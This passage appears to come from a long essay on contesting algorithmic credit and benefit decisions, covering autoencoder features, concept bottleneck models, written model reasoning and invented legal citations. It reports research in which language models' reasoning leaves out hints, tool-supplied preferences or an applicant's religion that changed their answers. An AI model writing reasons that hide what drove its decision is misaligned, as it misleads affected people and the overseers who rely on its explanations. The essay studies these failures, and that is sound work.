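By this measure, two autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap and larger autoencoders reduced it. An older design with the penalty in the loss above was more stable than newer designs that keep the $k$ largest activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that how an autoencoder functions does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

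Features that did not recur could still be meaningful. One responded to definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, and its label scored 0.91. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and its label scored only 0.46. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had better labels.

In an appeal, the lender's expert might find a "payday-loan repayments" feature while the applicant's expert, using the same method on the same model, finds nothing like it. If a notice listed five features and each had a 42% chance of appearing in a second run, all five would appear about 1% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because analysts would choose features with clear labels. But the lender could also train several autoencoders and keep the one with the least embarrassing labels, much as it could choose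 a convenient counterfactual.

A court or regulator could limit that by accepting only features that recur in several runs. The lender would then have fewer names to use, so more of the score would fall into the remainder.

Leask and colleagues found that even a clear feature may not be a basic unit. When they trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of an existing one, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany. To check such breakdowns, they had a language model pick the original feature out of five using descriptions of the parts. It was right in 73% of 1,000 trials, against 20% by chance. They conclude that no single size of autoencoder is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

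That is reasonable advice for research, but the two sides in an appeal have different tasks. If a harmless-sounding feature called "household spending" breaks down into "grocery bills" and "no transfers from a spouse", the applicant has grounds to argue that the lender considered her marital status.

An advantage of neurons is that two experts with the same stored model will get the same ones, because neither has to train anything to find them. The experts may still describe a neuron differently, and a retrained model will have new neurons.

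### Whether the person can get access

To run these tests, an expert needs the stored model, the applicant's file and embedding, and the autoencoder if the lender used one. Labeling a feature also requires records from many other customers, because an expert cannot tell from one embedding what a feature usually responds to. The lender cannot simply give the applicant those records, so under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* it would first send them to a regulator or court.

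Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single graphics processor to train each autoencoder for a language model with roughly two billion parameters. The expert's time would probably cost more, and few people who are refused an ordinary loan could pay for it. A consumer organisation or a regulator could spread the cost over many complaints about the same model.

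Researchers have done most of this work on open models, which anyone can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody knows whether the new neuron methods work on models whose designs AI companies haven't disclosed, but thinks it reasonable to expect that some will. Nobody will know whether the methods work on a lender's private model either until someone tests them there.

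### Uses in finance and medicine

Some published work applies these methods in finance. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater, two quantitative analysts at Barclays, used existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma language models. They wrote a few sentences containing bias about sex, marital status or ethnicity and found the features these sentences activated. They then built a system to flag loan texts in which such features made up a large share of the active ones. The share was 41% for a text describing a single mother with irregular income as a high risk, and 36% for one attributing a refusal to defaults among female entrepreneurs.

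The experiment used invented texts and examined how people might write about applicants, so it did not explain a credit model's decisions. The labels also look too broad, since features labelled as bias-related made up 25% of those active in a text that mentioned only income and debt-to-income ratio. A simple search for words about an applicant's sex would have separated the five published examples equally well.

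Classifiers trained on labeled examples may be better for concepts that people can already name. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as these classifiers. Korznikov and colleagues also cite several studies from 2025 in which autoencoders generalized poorly or underperformed on practical tasks.

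Goodfire lists research that used interpretability to find Alzheimer's biomarkers. It also lists a deployment at the Japanese company Rakuten that detects personal data with probes built on autoencoder features. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) treats user embeddings as mixtures of understandable patterns of behaviour, the type of analysis a lender would need. None of these projects shows a borrower, patient or benefit claimant using a learned feature to overturn a decision.

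*EXPOSE* (2026), which analyses images of tissue samples, suggests a way to avoid the unexplained remainder. An autoencoder turns each embedding of 768 numbers into 3,840 sparse features, and the later steps of the analysis use those features in place of the original embedding. A lender could do the same by fitting its score directly to $f$:

$$s = \sum_i \theta_i f_i + b,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. The reconstruction error would then play no part in the decision, although the lender would still have to label the features and show that the labels were right. This would also be a different model, and it would decide some cases differently. If the lender had simply dropped the remainder from the second applicant's score, she would have got the loan.

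## Models built to decide through named concepts

Analysts label a learned feature only after training, so the label may be wrong or incomplete. A lender can avoid this by choosing the names before training. In a concept bottleneck model, people write a list of concepts, such as "out of work" or "pays rent on time", and a network learns to estimate each one from the raw record. A second, usually much simpler formula then calculates the score from those estimates alone.

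### From raw data to concepts to a decision

Let $x$ be the raw record, $g(x)$ the list of estimated concepts and $f$ the formula that turns them into a score, so the decision depends on $f(g(x))$. For each past customer $i$, training requires the record $x_i$, the outcome $y_i$ (such as whether the customer fell behind) and the true value $c_{ij}$ of each concept $j$. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare several ways of training the two parts. The joint method trains them together by minimising

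$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong outcomes, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong estimates of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ determines how much the concepts matter. If $\lambda$ were zero, the model would be an ordinary network and its "concepts" could stand for anything. The independent method trains $g$ to estimate the concepts and separately trains $f$ on their true values, so neither part can adapt to the other.

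If an estimate is wrong, a person can replace it with the true value and recalculate $f$. Suppose the lender in our example builds such a model, and the refused applicant has a new employer who pays her at irregular intervals. The network gives a probability of 0.9 that she is out of work. She needs a score of at least 0.

| Concept | Weight | Estimate | Contribution | After correction | Contribution |
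|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of work | −1.0 | 0.9 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Pays rent on time | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| High card use | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.40 | 0.8 | −0.40 |
| Lives alone | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.60 | 1.0 | −0.60 |
| Constant | | | 0.60 | | 0.60 |
| Score | | | −0.50 | | 0.40 |
| Decision | | | Refused | | Approved |

She can appeal on the ground that a fact is wrong by sending her payslips. The mistake has its own line here, whereas an embedding would have spread it over many unnamed numbers. She doesn't have to find out why the network made the mistake, because the correction replaces the network's estimate.

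The table also lets her challenge an improper criterion. She does live alone, but she can argue that the lender is using this as a substitute for marital status. If the lender removed that line, she would score 0.10 and get the loan, even if it ignored her payslips. The lender would then have to refit the other weights before scoring anyone else. A regulator could have objected to the concept before the lender refused anybody.

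Written definitions also partly restore the applicant's ability to argue that a rule was misapplied. If the lender's definition of "out of work" excludes parental leave but the network counts parental leave as being out of work, she can point to the difference. A circumstance that no concept covers, such as her employer's refund, is still as hard to raise as it was with the points card.

### Accuracy since 2020

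Koh and colleagues first tested the idea on knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists already recorded, such as bone spurs. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the joint model's typical error was 0.418, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441. Correcting two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3. The researchers simulated these corrections by copying true values from the dataset, but in an appeal the lender and the applicant may disagree about the true value.

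Their other test was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing color, and using these concepts reduced accuracy somewhat. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found larger losses of accuracy when they classified photographs of objects and places using concepts that a language model had suggested. The loss almost disappeared for objects when they used a better encoder, the network that turns each image into an embedding.

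| Test | Accuracy through concepts | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (2020) | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Objects, older encoder (2026) | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places, older encoder (2026) | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| Objects, best encoder (2026) | 96.1% | 96.6% |

Newer systems can also find the concepts automatically. Without anyone labeling concepts by hand, *AnyBottle* (2026) matched the accuracy of an unrestricted model on most of six image datasets and came within two points on the others. This removes much of the work of building such a model, but it is again unclear whether a concept's name describes what the network measures.

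Language models have made larger and more flexible bottlenecks possible. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model, Steerling, with more than 100,000 concepts, far too many for an applicant to read. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with a written description of the image, which a separate classifier uses to decide. *Chat-CBM* (2025) has a language model make the final decision from the concepts, so a person can add or remove concepts in ordinary words. An applicant could use this to mention her refund, but she could no longer redo the sum because the decision would not use fixed weights.

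A reviewer at the lender also has to notice that a concept is wrong. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to identify fraudulent emails, some unaided and others with help from a model. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw its six concepts. Across all the emails, adding the concepts to the answer made no significant difference. From this study and a second one using photographs of sparrows, they conclude that concepts improve accuracy only if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the model. "Out of work" should be easy to identify, since a reviewer can check it against a payslip, but "financially unstable" would not be.

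### Information hidden behind a correct name

Concept bottleneck models have a defect called leakage, in which an estimated concept carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose the lender trains both parts jointly, and the network estimates "high card use" at 0.6 for married people who have it and 0.9 for unmarried people who have it. Both estimates are correct, because anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". But if the concept's weight is −4, high card use lowers a married applicant's score by 2.4 points and an unmarried applicant's by 3.6.

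Our applicant would receive a notice citing high card use, see from her statements that it was true, and probably not appeal. Being unmarried would have lowered her score by 1.2 points without appearing in the explanation. If a reviewer confirmed a married applicant's high card use and corrected the value from 0.6 to 1, that applicant would lose another 1.6 points for a fact the lender had already counted.

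Koh and colleagues saw a version of this problem in 2020. When they set $\lambda$ very low for the X-ray model, replacing its concept estimates with the true values slightly increased its error. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues give a medical example of how leakage arises. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. No concept records this, so the model may learn to encode it in the value for tumor grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change the information about spread.

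Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much the estimated and true concepts reveal about the outcome. For concept $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the estimate, $c_i$ the true value, $H(y)$ the uncertainty about the outcome, and $I$ the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If knowing people's true card use removes 5% of the uncertainty about default and the model's estimate removes 12%, the score is 0.07. A second score measures how much the concepts reveal about one another.

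Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial data, and both predicted about 99% of concepts and outcomes correctly. When the researchers corrected every concept, one model performed as well as the true concepts allowed, and the other fell 30 percentage points short. An expert acting for an applicant should therefore ask for the model's accuracy both before and after its concepts are corrected.

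A low leakage score is not enough either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that one design scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image and did not use its concepts. Tapli and colleagues found a related fault in several recent models. If both parts only multiply by a matrix, then

$$W_f(W_c h) = (W_f W_c)\,h,$$

and the model can do whatever a single matrix applied to the embedding $h$ could do, whatever the concepts are called. Such models identified objects with more than 85% accuracy when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. After the researchers added a nonlinear step between the embedding and the concepts, using irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy by about 25 points. A court's expert could run the same test on a lender's model. If it predicts default equally well with nonsense names, the real names explain nothing.

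The safest design trains the two parts independently and passes on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. Parisini and colleagues explain that such a model is, by definition, free of leakage. It can still be wrong about a concept, perhaps more often for people with irregular pay, but they can see the error and correct it.

Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) objects that this strictness makes models impractical, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model that also used 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. Corrections still worked well on this model because training also penalised mistakes it made when given the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is useful, and sees no reason to prefer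 a less accurate model whose explanations are no more complete.

This is a good argument for an applicant who wants to correct a wrong fact, since her payslips would still change the score. It works less well for a lender defending a refusal, because the unnamed numbers may encode an improper criterion. If those numbers form a separate part of a linear score, an expert can at least test them as they would test an autoencoder's unexplained remainder. When the same information leaks into a named concept, it is harder for the expert to separate it from that concept.

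### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand from the start. She calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. When data consist of meaningful features, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well, and understanding a model helps its developers find mistakes in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

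Rudin's best example is COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case, which needs more than 130 entries about each person. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A 19-year-old man with no record can see that the model counts only his age and sex against him, and he can object to both. A judge can see that the model does not use the seriousness of the present crime. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not use it either, but many judges may not know that.

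Short models are also less likely to be affected by factual errors. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of a typing mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. With three entries, it is about 3%.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work, because experts must choose the features and finding a short, accurate model can be computationally hard. Concept bottlenecks also require concept labels for training. Koh and colleagues point out that good concepts can reduce the number of examples a model needs, and their X-ray model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. A lender would already have some labels, such as income verified from payslips.

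Critics of Rudin's position can also point to patterns that nobody has named. Rudin replies that if a pattern helps a complex model, an interpretable one might find it too. That is plausible for a threshold on income, but less so for a relationship among hundreds of payments. A researcher can describe such a relationship only after finding it, and some may have no short description.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed even for data with named features. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The best interpretable model came within 0.02 of the best opaque one on six datasets and was 0.064 behind on the other. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a points card does, sometimes did far worse. In credit scoring, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*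 (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which methods that combine many models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

### What a deployed lending model implies

Nubank's nuFormer is a harder case for Rudin, because it improved on a model that already had 291 named features. The gain in AUC was only 1.25%, or about one point. But Braithwaite and colleagues report that after deployment a long-term business measure rose by 32%, as much as the bank usually gains in a year. They also report a 2.23% gain in AUC for a separate lending model. A bank is unlikely to give up improvements of this size voluntarily.

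Nubank's earlier model combined its named features through many decision trees, which are harder to follow than a scorecard, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy a fully interpretable model would lose. A short scorecard might lose considerably more. For an appeal, though, named features matter more than a simple model. An applicant can prove that a recorded missed payment isn't hers and ask for a new score, even if she could never calculate the score herself. Nubank could return to its earlier features, so it would have to give up at most about one point of AUC on that task to decide from named quantities.

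Nubank might lose less accuracy with a concept bottleneck. It already uses nuFormer's design to predict customers' income and spending, named quantities that a customer could dispute. Slope's model for small businesses goes further by passing predictions of observable payments to a credit model. Braithwaite and colleagues do not report how accurately Nubank could predict default from such estimates alone.

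Rudin suggests banning opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. Such a ban would not cover nuFormer if even a small performance advantage counts. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are, so that a regulator could judge whether the opaque model's extra accuracy justifies losing grounds for appeal.

The regulator would also have to allow for appeals, since a more accurate model can leave more people wrongly refused if fewer of them win. Suppose a new model reduces wrong refusals by a fraction $r$, and the lender used to reverse a fraction $a$ of them on appeal. To leave fewer people wrongly refused than before, it must now reverse a fraction $b$ such that

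$$b > 1 - \frac{1-a}{1-r}.$$

Suppose a lender used to reverse 20% of its wrongful refusals on appeal. If a new model makes 10% fewer wrongful refusals, the lender must reverse just over 11% of them to leave no more applicants wrongly refused than before. If the model makes only 2% fewer, the lender must reverse more than 18%, almost as large a share as before.

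## Reasons written by language models

A concept bottleneck model can give an applicant named quantities to dispute because people chose the names before training. A language model can write reasons for any decision, even if nobody has named the features behind it. A lender could have the language model read the application, make the decision and explain it, have it draft reasons for a loan officer to sign, or keep its existing credit model and use the language model only to turn scores into sentences. The refused applicant might receive the same letter in all three cases, citing debts that are too high for her income, but the letter would be wrong in different ways and she would need different evidence to show it.

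### How written reasoning can leave out the cause

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If $x$ is the application, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, the probability of a refusal is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

In this formula, a fact in the application, such as being unmarried, can affect the answer directly, through $P(a \mid x, r)$, because the network still has access to the whole application when it answers. It can also affect which reasoning the model writes, through $P(r \mid x)$, for example by making the model more likely to describe the same debt as alarming. The text need not mention marital status in either case, so even reasoning that did lead to the refusal may omit the fact that made the model reason that way.

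### Planting a hint

Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic ran a well-known version of this test in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

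Those models are now old. Young repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint. Larger models were not clearly better.

| What the hint claimed | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
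|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Ordinary case files contain material similar to the two hints that models acknowledged least often. A benefit file may include an earlier refusal and a caseworker's opinion of the claimant. If either swayed a language model, the claimant would want to know, because the refusal, for instance, might have been a mistake.

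The exact rates are uncertain. Young used another language model to judge the reasoning for the main figures, and classifying the same runs a different way gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young thinks this is probably because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed. A lender therefore could not cite a published rate as evidence that its own letters are accurate.

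The hint also appeared far more often in the reasoning than in the final answer. A rougher count based on keywords found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An applicant normally receives only the final answer, so a lender that stores and discloses the full reasoning would give her a much better chance of finding an improper influence. However, some AI companies show their customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the lender may not have the full text.

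### Influences that arrive in documents

In Young's test, the hint is in the prompt, next to the question. A lending system would more likely use a software tool to fetch bank records and emails, then work out what they imply. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference. They gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, and then a task where that preference could affect the answer. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool call, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history.

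Gema and colleagues did not count a mere mention of the preference. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to it. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then the share that follow it silently is

$$U = F(1 - V).$$

If half of all answers follow the preference and $V$ drops from 0.8 to 0.3, silent influence rises from 10% to 35% of answers, although the preference has no more effect than before.

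All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the information from raw material. The problem extends to large models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool for seven of them, but in some cases only because they disclosed information from the user's message less often. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

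These tasks concerned political and ethical preferences rather than credit, so the figures may not apply to lending. But the models generally disclosed least when raw material reached them through a tool, as bank transactions do.

### The same debt, described two ways

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested loan decisions. They had one language model read a sample of applications and suggest facts that might affect a decision. For each suggestion, a program produced two versions of every application it tested, differing only in that fact. The researchers then looked for facts that changed decisions but appeared as a justification in the reasoning in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

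In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, treating the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Over 2,500 synthetic applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 loans. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

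A single changed decision would prove little, because irrelevant differences in wording can also change a model's answer. The researchers therefore compared the number of changes in each direction, $b$ and $c$, using McNemar's test:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

If religion had no effect, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. Suppose 240 decisions change, 150 in favour of one group and 90 in favour of the other. The statistic is 15, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 10,000 tests.

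The hiring results were similar. Several of the seven models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans, typically by about three to five points, without citing sex or race. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The effects are also small, so they do not show that religion decided any particular applicant's case.

The loan example still shows why an improper criterion is hard to find in a fluent letter. The rejected applicant would read that her debt was too high for her income, check the ratio against her own records and find it correct. Regulation B forbids lenders to refuse credit because of religion and requires them to state the factors they actually considered, and the lender could have broken both rules. She could not discover this without seeing whether the model's decision changes when only her religion does.

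### When an official signs the draft

An official who must sign a decision can reject bad reasons written by a model, but may have little time to check them. Nevada planned a system like this for appeals over unemployment benefits. According to Pasquale, a Google service would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supply its analysis. A referee would then sign the decision or revise it. The agency expected the process to take five minutes instead of three hours.

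A referee who had conducted the hearing might need only five minutes to recognise a good summary of it. That would hardly be enough time for another referee to check the summary, because an hour of speech comes to roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. Nevada also planned to investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the draft. This could help the state find faults in the software, but it makes agreeing the easier choice for a busy referee.

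Mistakes of fact are the most serious risk. Experts whom Pasquale cites warned that a Nevada court cannot substitute its judgment for the referee's, so a claimant might be unable to undo an error that the referee missed when signing the decision. If the software misread a date in the transcript and concluded that she had resigned before her employer cut her hours, she might find no court willing to hear her appeal, even though it had a clear factual ground.

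Pasquale argues that checking facts is not enough, because the duty to think about a case cannot be delegated. The legal basis is an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a site that First Nations women considered sacred. A minister had to consider what people had written about the site but relied on a summary, which the judges held was not enough. Justice Burchett wrote that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues raised by these documents", and Justice Kiefel added that someone who reads only a summary considers another person's view of the arguments.

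Some defenders of drafting software compare it to a law clerk who writes memos for a judge. Pasquale replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, while a language model only predicts the next word. This part of the argument is weak, since a draft can be correct however the software produced it. *Tickner* provides a better argument because human staff wrote the summary in that case. Under its reasoning, even a flawless machine summary would not discharge the minister's duty.

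Pasquale would exempt simple, low-stakes decisions from this duty, such as ticketing a driver filmed running a red light. In another Australian case, the submissions exceeded 700 pages, and Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page as long as the minister considers the core arguments. The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale also discusses, goes further and argues that approving other people's work without much thought can be a sensible way to get decent decisions without using too many resources.

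The duty gives the affected person a ground of appeal that does not depend on the content of the reasons. She can argue that nobody considered her evidence, even if she cannot fault the decision itself. This is difficult to prove. Samaha doubts that audits of officials' thoughtfulness would work well, partly because thoughtfulness is hard to define and verify. Software can make some evidence easier to get by recording how long a referee had the draft open, which documents she viewed and whether she changed anything. A referee who signed after 40 seconds without opening the claimant's letter did not consider it. But such records help most in countries that recognise the duty. Pasquale notes that American law emphasises the explanation rather than the official's consideration of the case.

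### Judgments that nobody could find

Some mistakes in machine-written reasons are easy to expose. On 11 August 2026 the customs commissioner in Mumbai issued an order against Quanta Logistics that relied on two Supreme Court judgments. The company could not find the judgments in any database, and it asked the customs department for copies but received none. Joshi, in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*, reports that Quanta accused the commissioner of using AI without thinking independently about the case. On 30 October the Bombay High Court quashed the order with the department's agreement and sent the case back for a new decision.

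The department gave in, so the court did not need to decide what had happened. In Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest*, Kerry Thornhill points out that the court's order does not record that the judges checked the citations or that the department admitted using AI.

India's Supreme Court had gone further in September. A customs officer had fined a man about 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown, and the Gujarat High Court had dismissed his appeal. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026), the judges explain that they looked up the officer's sources themselves. Some did not exist, and some real judgments did not support the points the officer had cited them for. The Court set the penalty aside without considering whether the man had misdeclared the diamonds, and sent the case to a different officer. It applied an earlier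 ruling that a decision is void if it uses any invented precedent, whether or not the precedent affected the result.

That rule is unusually generous to the affected person, who needs only to show that the citation is false. When she contests a factual error, she often has to show that correcting it would change the outcome. In another case, Thyagarajan's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* reports that a state tax officer admitted using AI to draft an order with non-existent and irrelevant citations. The Gujarat High Court quashed the order and directed strict verification and human oversight, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026).

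Thornhill explains that Quanta's ground was so easy to find because Supreme Court judgments are public, and the company could check them without access to anything inside the customs department. If the order had relied on an unexplained risk score, the company would have needed the department to keep the data behind the score and to let someone with authority run the calculation again. Other statements in a decision are harder to check than public judgments but easier to check than an unexplained score.

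| Statement in the decision | What would show that it is false | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The Supreme Court has held that refunds count as income." | The published judgment | Anyone |
| "You received wages on 3 March." | Her bank statement | The affected person |
| "The model gave you a score of −0.60." | The stored model and her file | Someone with access to both |
| "We refused you because of your debts." | Decisions on files that differ only in other respects | Someone who can run the model many times |

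Invented citations may also become rarer, because an agency can have software look up every cited judgment before an official signs. This would help, but it would remove errors that people can already find themselves and leave the errors in the last two rows of the table.

### Putting a credit model's scores into words

The most modest use of a language model is to rewrite an explanation that another method has computed. Geng, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (February 2026), using records of 39,239 loans from LendingClub. They trained two credit models on 24 named features. One model adds up weighted features, and the other combines many decision trees. For each of 500 borrowers, they ranked the features by their contribution to the prediction, using Shapley values for the tree model. They then gave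 three language models two tasks.

In one task, language models received the ranking and had to reproduce it. The only error in 3,000 runs came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the number of late payments in the past two years to the number in the past two months. A borrower given that reason would have been misinformed about what the lender measured. The models only had to copy a list of names in order, which is easier than writing a refusal letter, so the study does not show how often they would add a false cause or direction when writing sentences.

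In the other task, the language model saw the borrower's data and the predicted probability of default, but not the ranking, and had to name the four most important features. The table gives the average number it got right. Picking four of the 24 features at random would get 0.7 right on average.

| Language model | Weighted sum, no examples | Weighted sum, two examples | Decision trees, no examples | Decision trees, two examples |
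|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Without examples, two of the three language models did worse than random guessing on the simpler credit model. Geng and colleagues suggest that language models rely on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky, which may not match what a particular credit model has learned. A notice based on these answers would sound sensible but usually list the wrong factors.

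Newer language models are much more capable than these three, but ability alone does not let them identify the reasons for a decision. Suppose two credit models give a borrower the same probability of default, one because of her income and the other because of her card use. A language model that sees only her data and the probability gets the same information in both cases, so it cannot tell which explanation is right. To find out, it would have to run the credit model on altered inputs, which means computing a post hoc explanation and making all the choices that involves.

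Geng and colleagues conclude that lenders should use language models to restate rankings, not to work them out. Even restating is difficult when the features are learned. If a language model turns "Coordinate 2" into a readable phrase about the applicant's spending, it adds a meaning that nobody has established. The applicant could then base her appeal on her spending when the coordinate recorded something else.

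### Does it matter what produced a reason?

A court can often judge a written reason without knowing where it came from. If a letter tells a claimant that she was refused a benefit because her income was above the legal limit, the court can look up the limit and add up her payslips. If her income was above the limit, she was not entitled to the benefit, whether an official or a language model wrote the letter. On this view, tests of faithfulness are irrelevant, because courts should ask whether the reasons are good, not how they came about.

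This argument is convincing when the law and the facts settle the result. It is much less convincing for loans and jobs, where several outcomes would be defensible. In Arcuschin and colleagues' example, both descriptions of the same debt are consistent with the file, and neither breaks a rule about debt. A reviewer who looks only at the stated reason will approve both, even though religion determined which one the model wrote.

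Defenders of machine-written reasons can add that loan officers also rationalise their decisions. Lawyers can question an officer under oath, but that may not reveal a motive the officer is unaware of. Questioning a language model afterwards is even less useful. Unless someone stored the original calculation, the model can only reread its earlier text and write another explanation, which may be no more faithful than the first.

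A lender that has kept its language model and the instructions it used can have the model decide 2,500 applications twice, with only the applicants' religion changed and no memory of the first round. This is one advantage over a loan officer, who can't be tested this way. An applicant who suspects an improper criterion should therefore ask for new runs of the model before she asks it for more reasons.

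## Evidence and review that do not require opening the model

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that rerunning a model can provide evidence for reversing a decision by showing either that equally good models disagree about the applicant or that an error in her file changed the result. She can also present evidence about something the model did not use.

### Models that disagree about the same person

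Engineers training a network make some choices for good reasons, make others by convention, and leave a few to chance, such as the network's random starting values. If a lender trained the network again with different choices, it would get a model that was about as accurate overall but decided some cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose our lender trains 100 such models and runs each one on the refused applicant's file, and 38 approve her while 62 refuse. If approval is the correct decision given her data, 62 models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 38 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 38% chance of being wrong. Theorem 4 in Freiesleben and colleagues' paper puts this generally:

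$$P\big(\hat{d}(x) \neq d(x)\big) \ge \min\big\{P(\hat{d}(x) = 1),\ P(\hat{d}(x) = 0)\big\},$$

where $d(x)$ is the correct decision for her file $x$, $\hat{d}(x)$ is a model's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), and the probabilities cover all the models that the training process might have produced.

The theorem assumes that her file is accurate and that the lender's model is a random draw from that process. A lender with good reason to think its model is better than the others can reject the second assumption. The figure of 0.38 is also an estimate from only 100 models, so the true bound could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.48.

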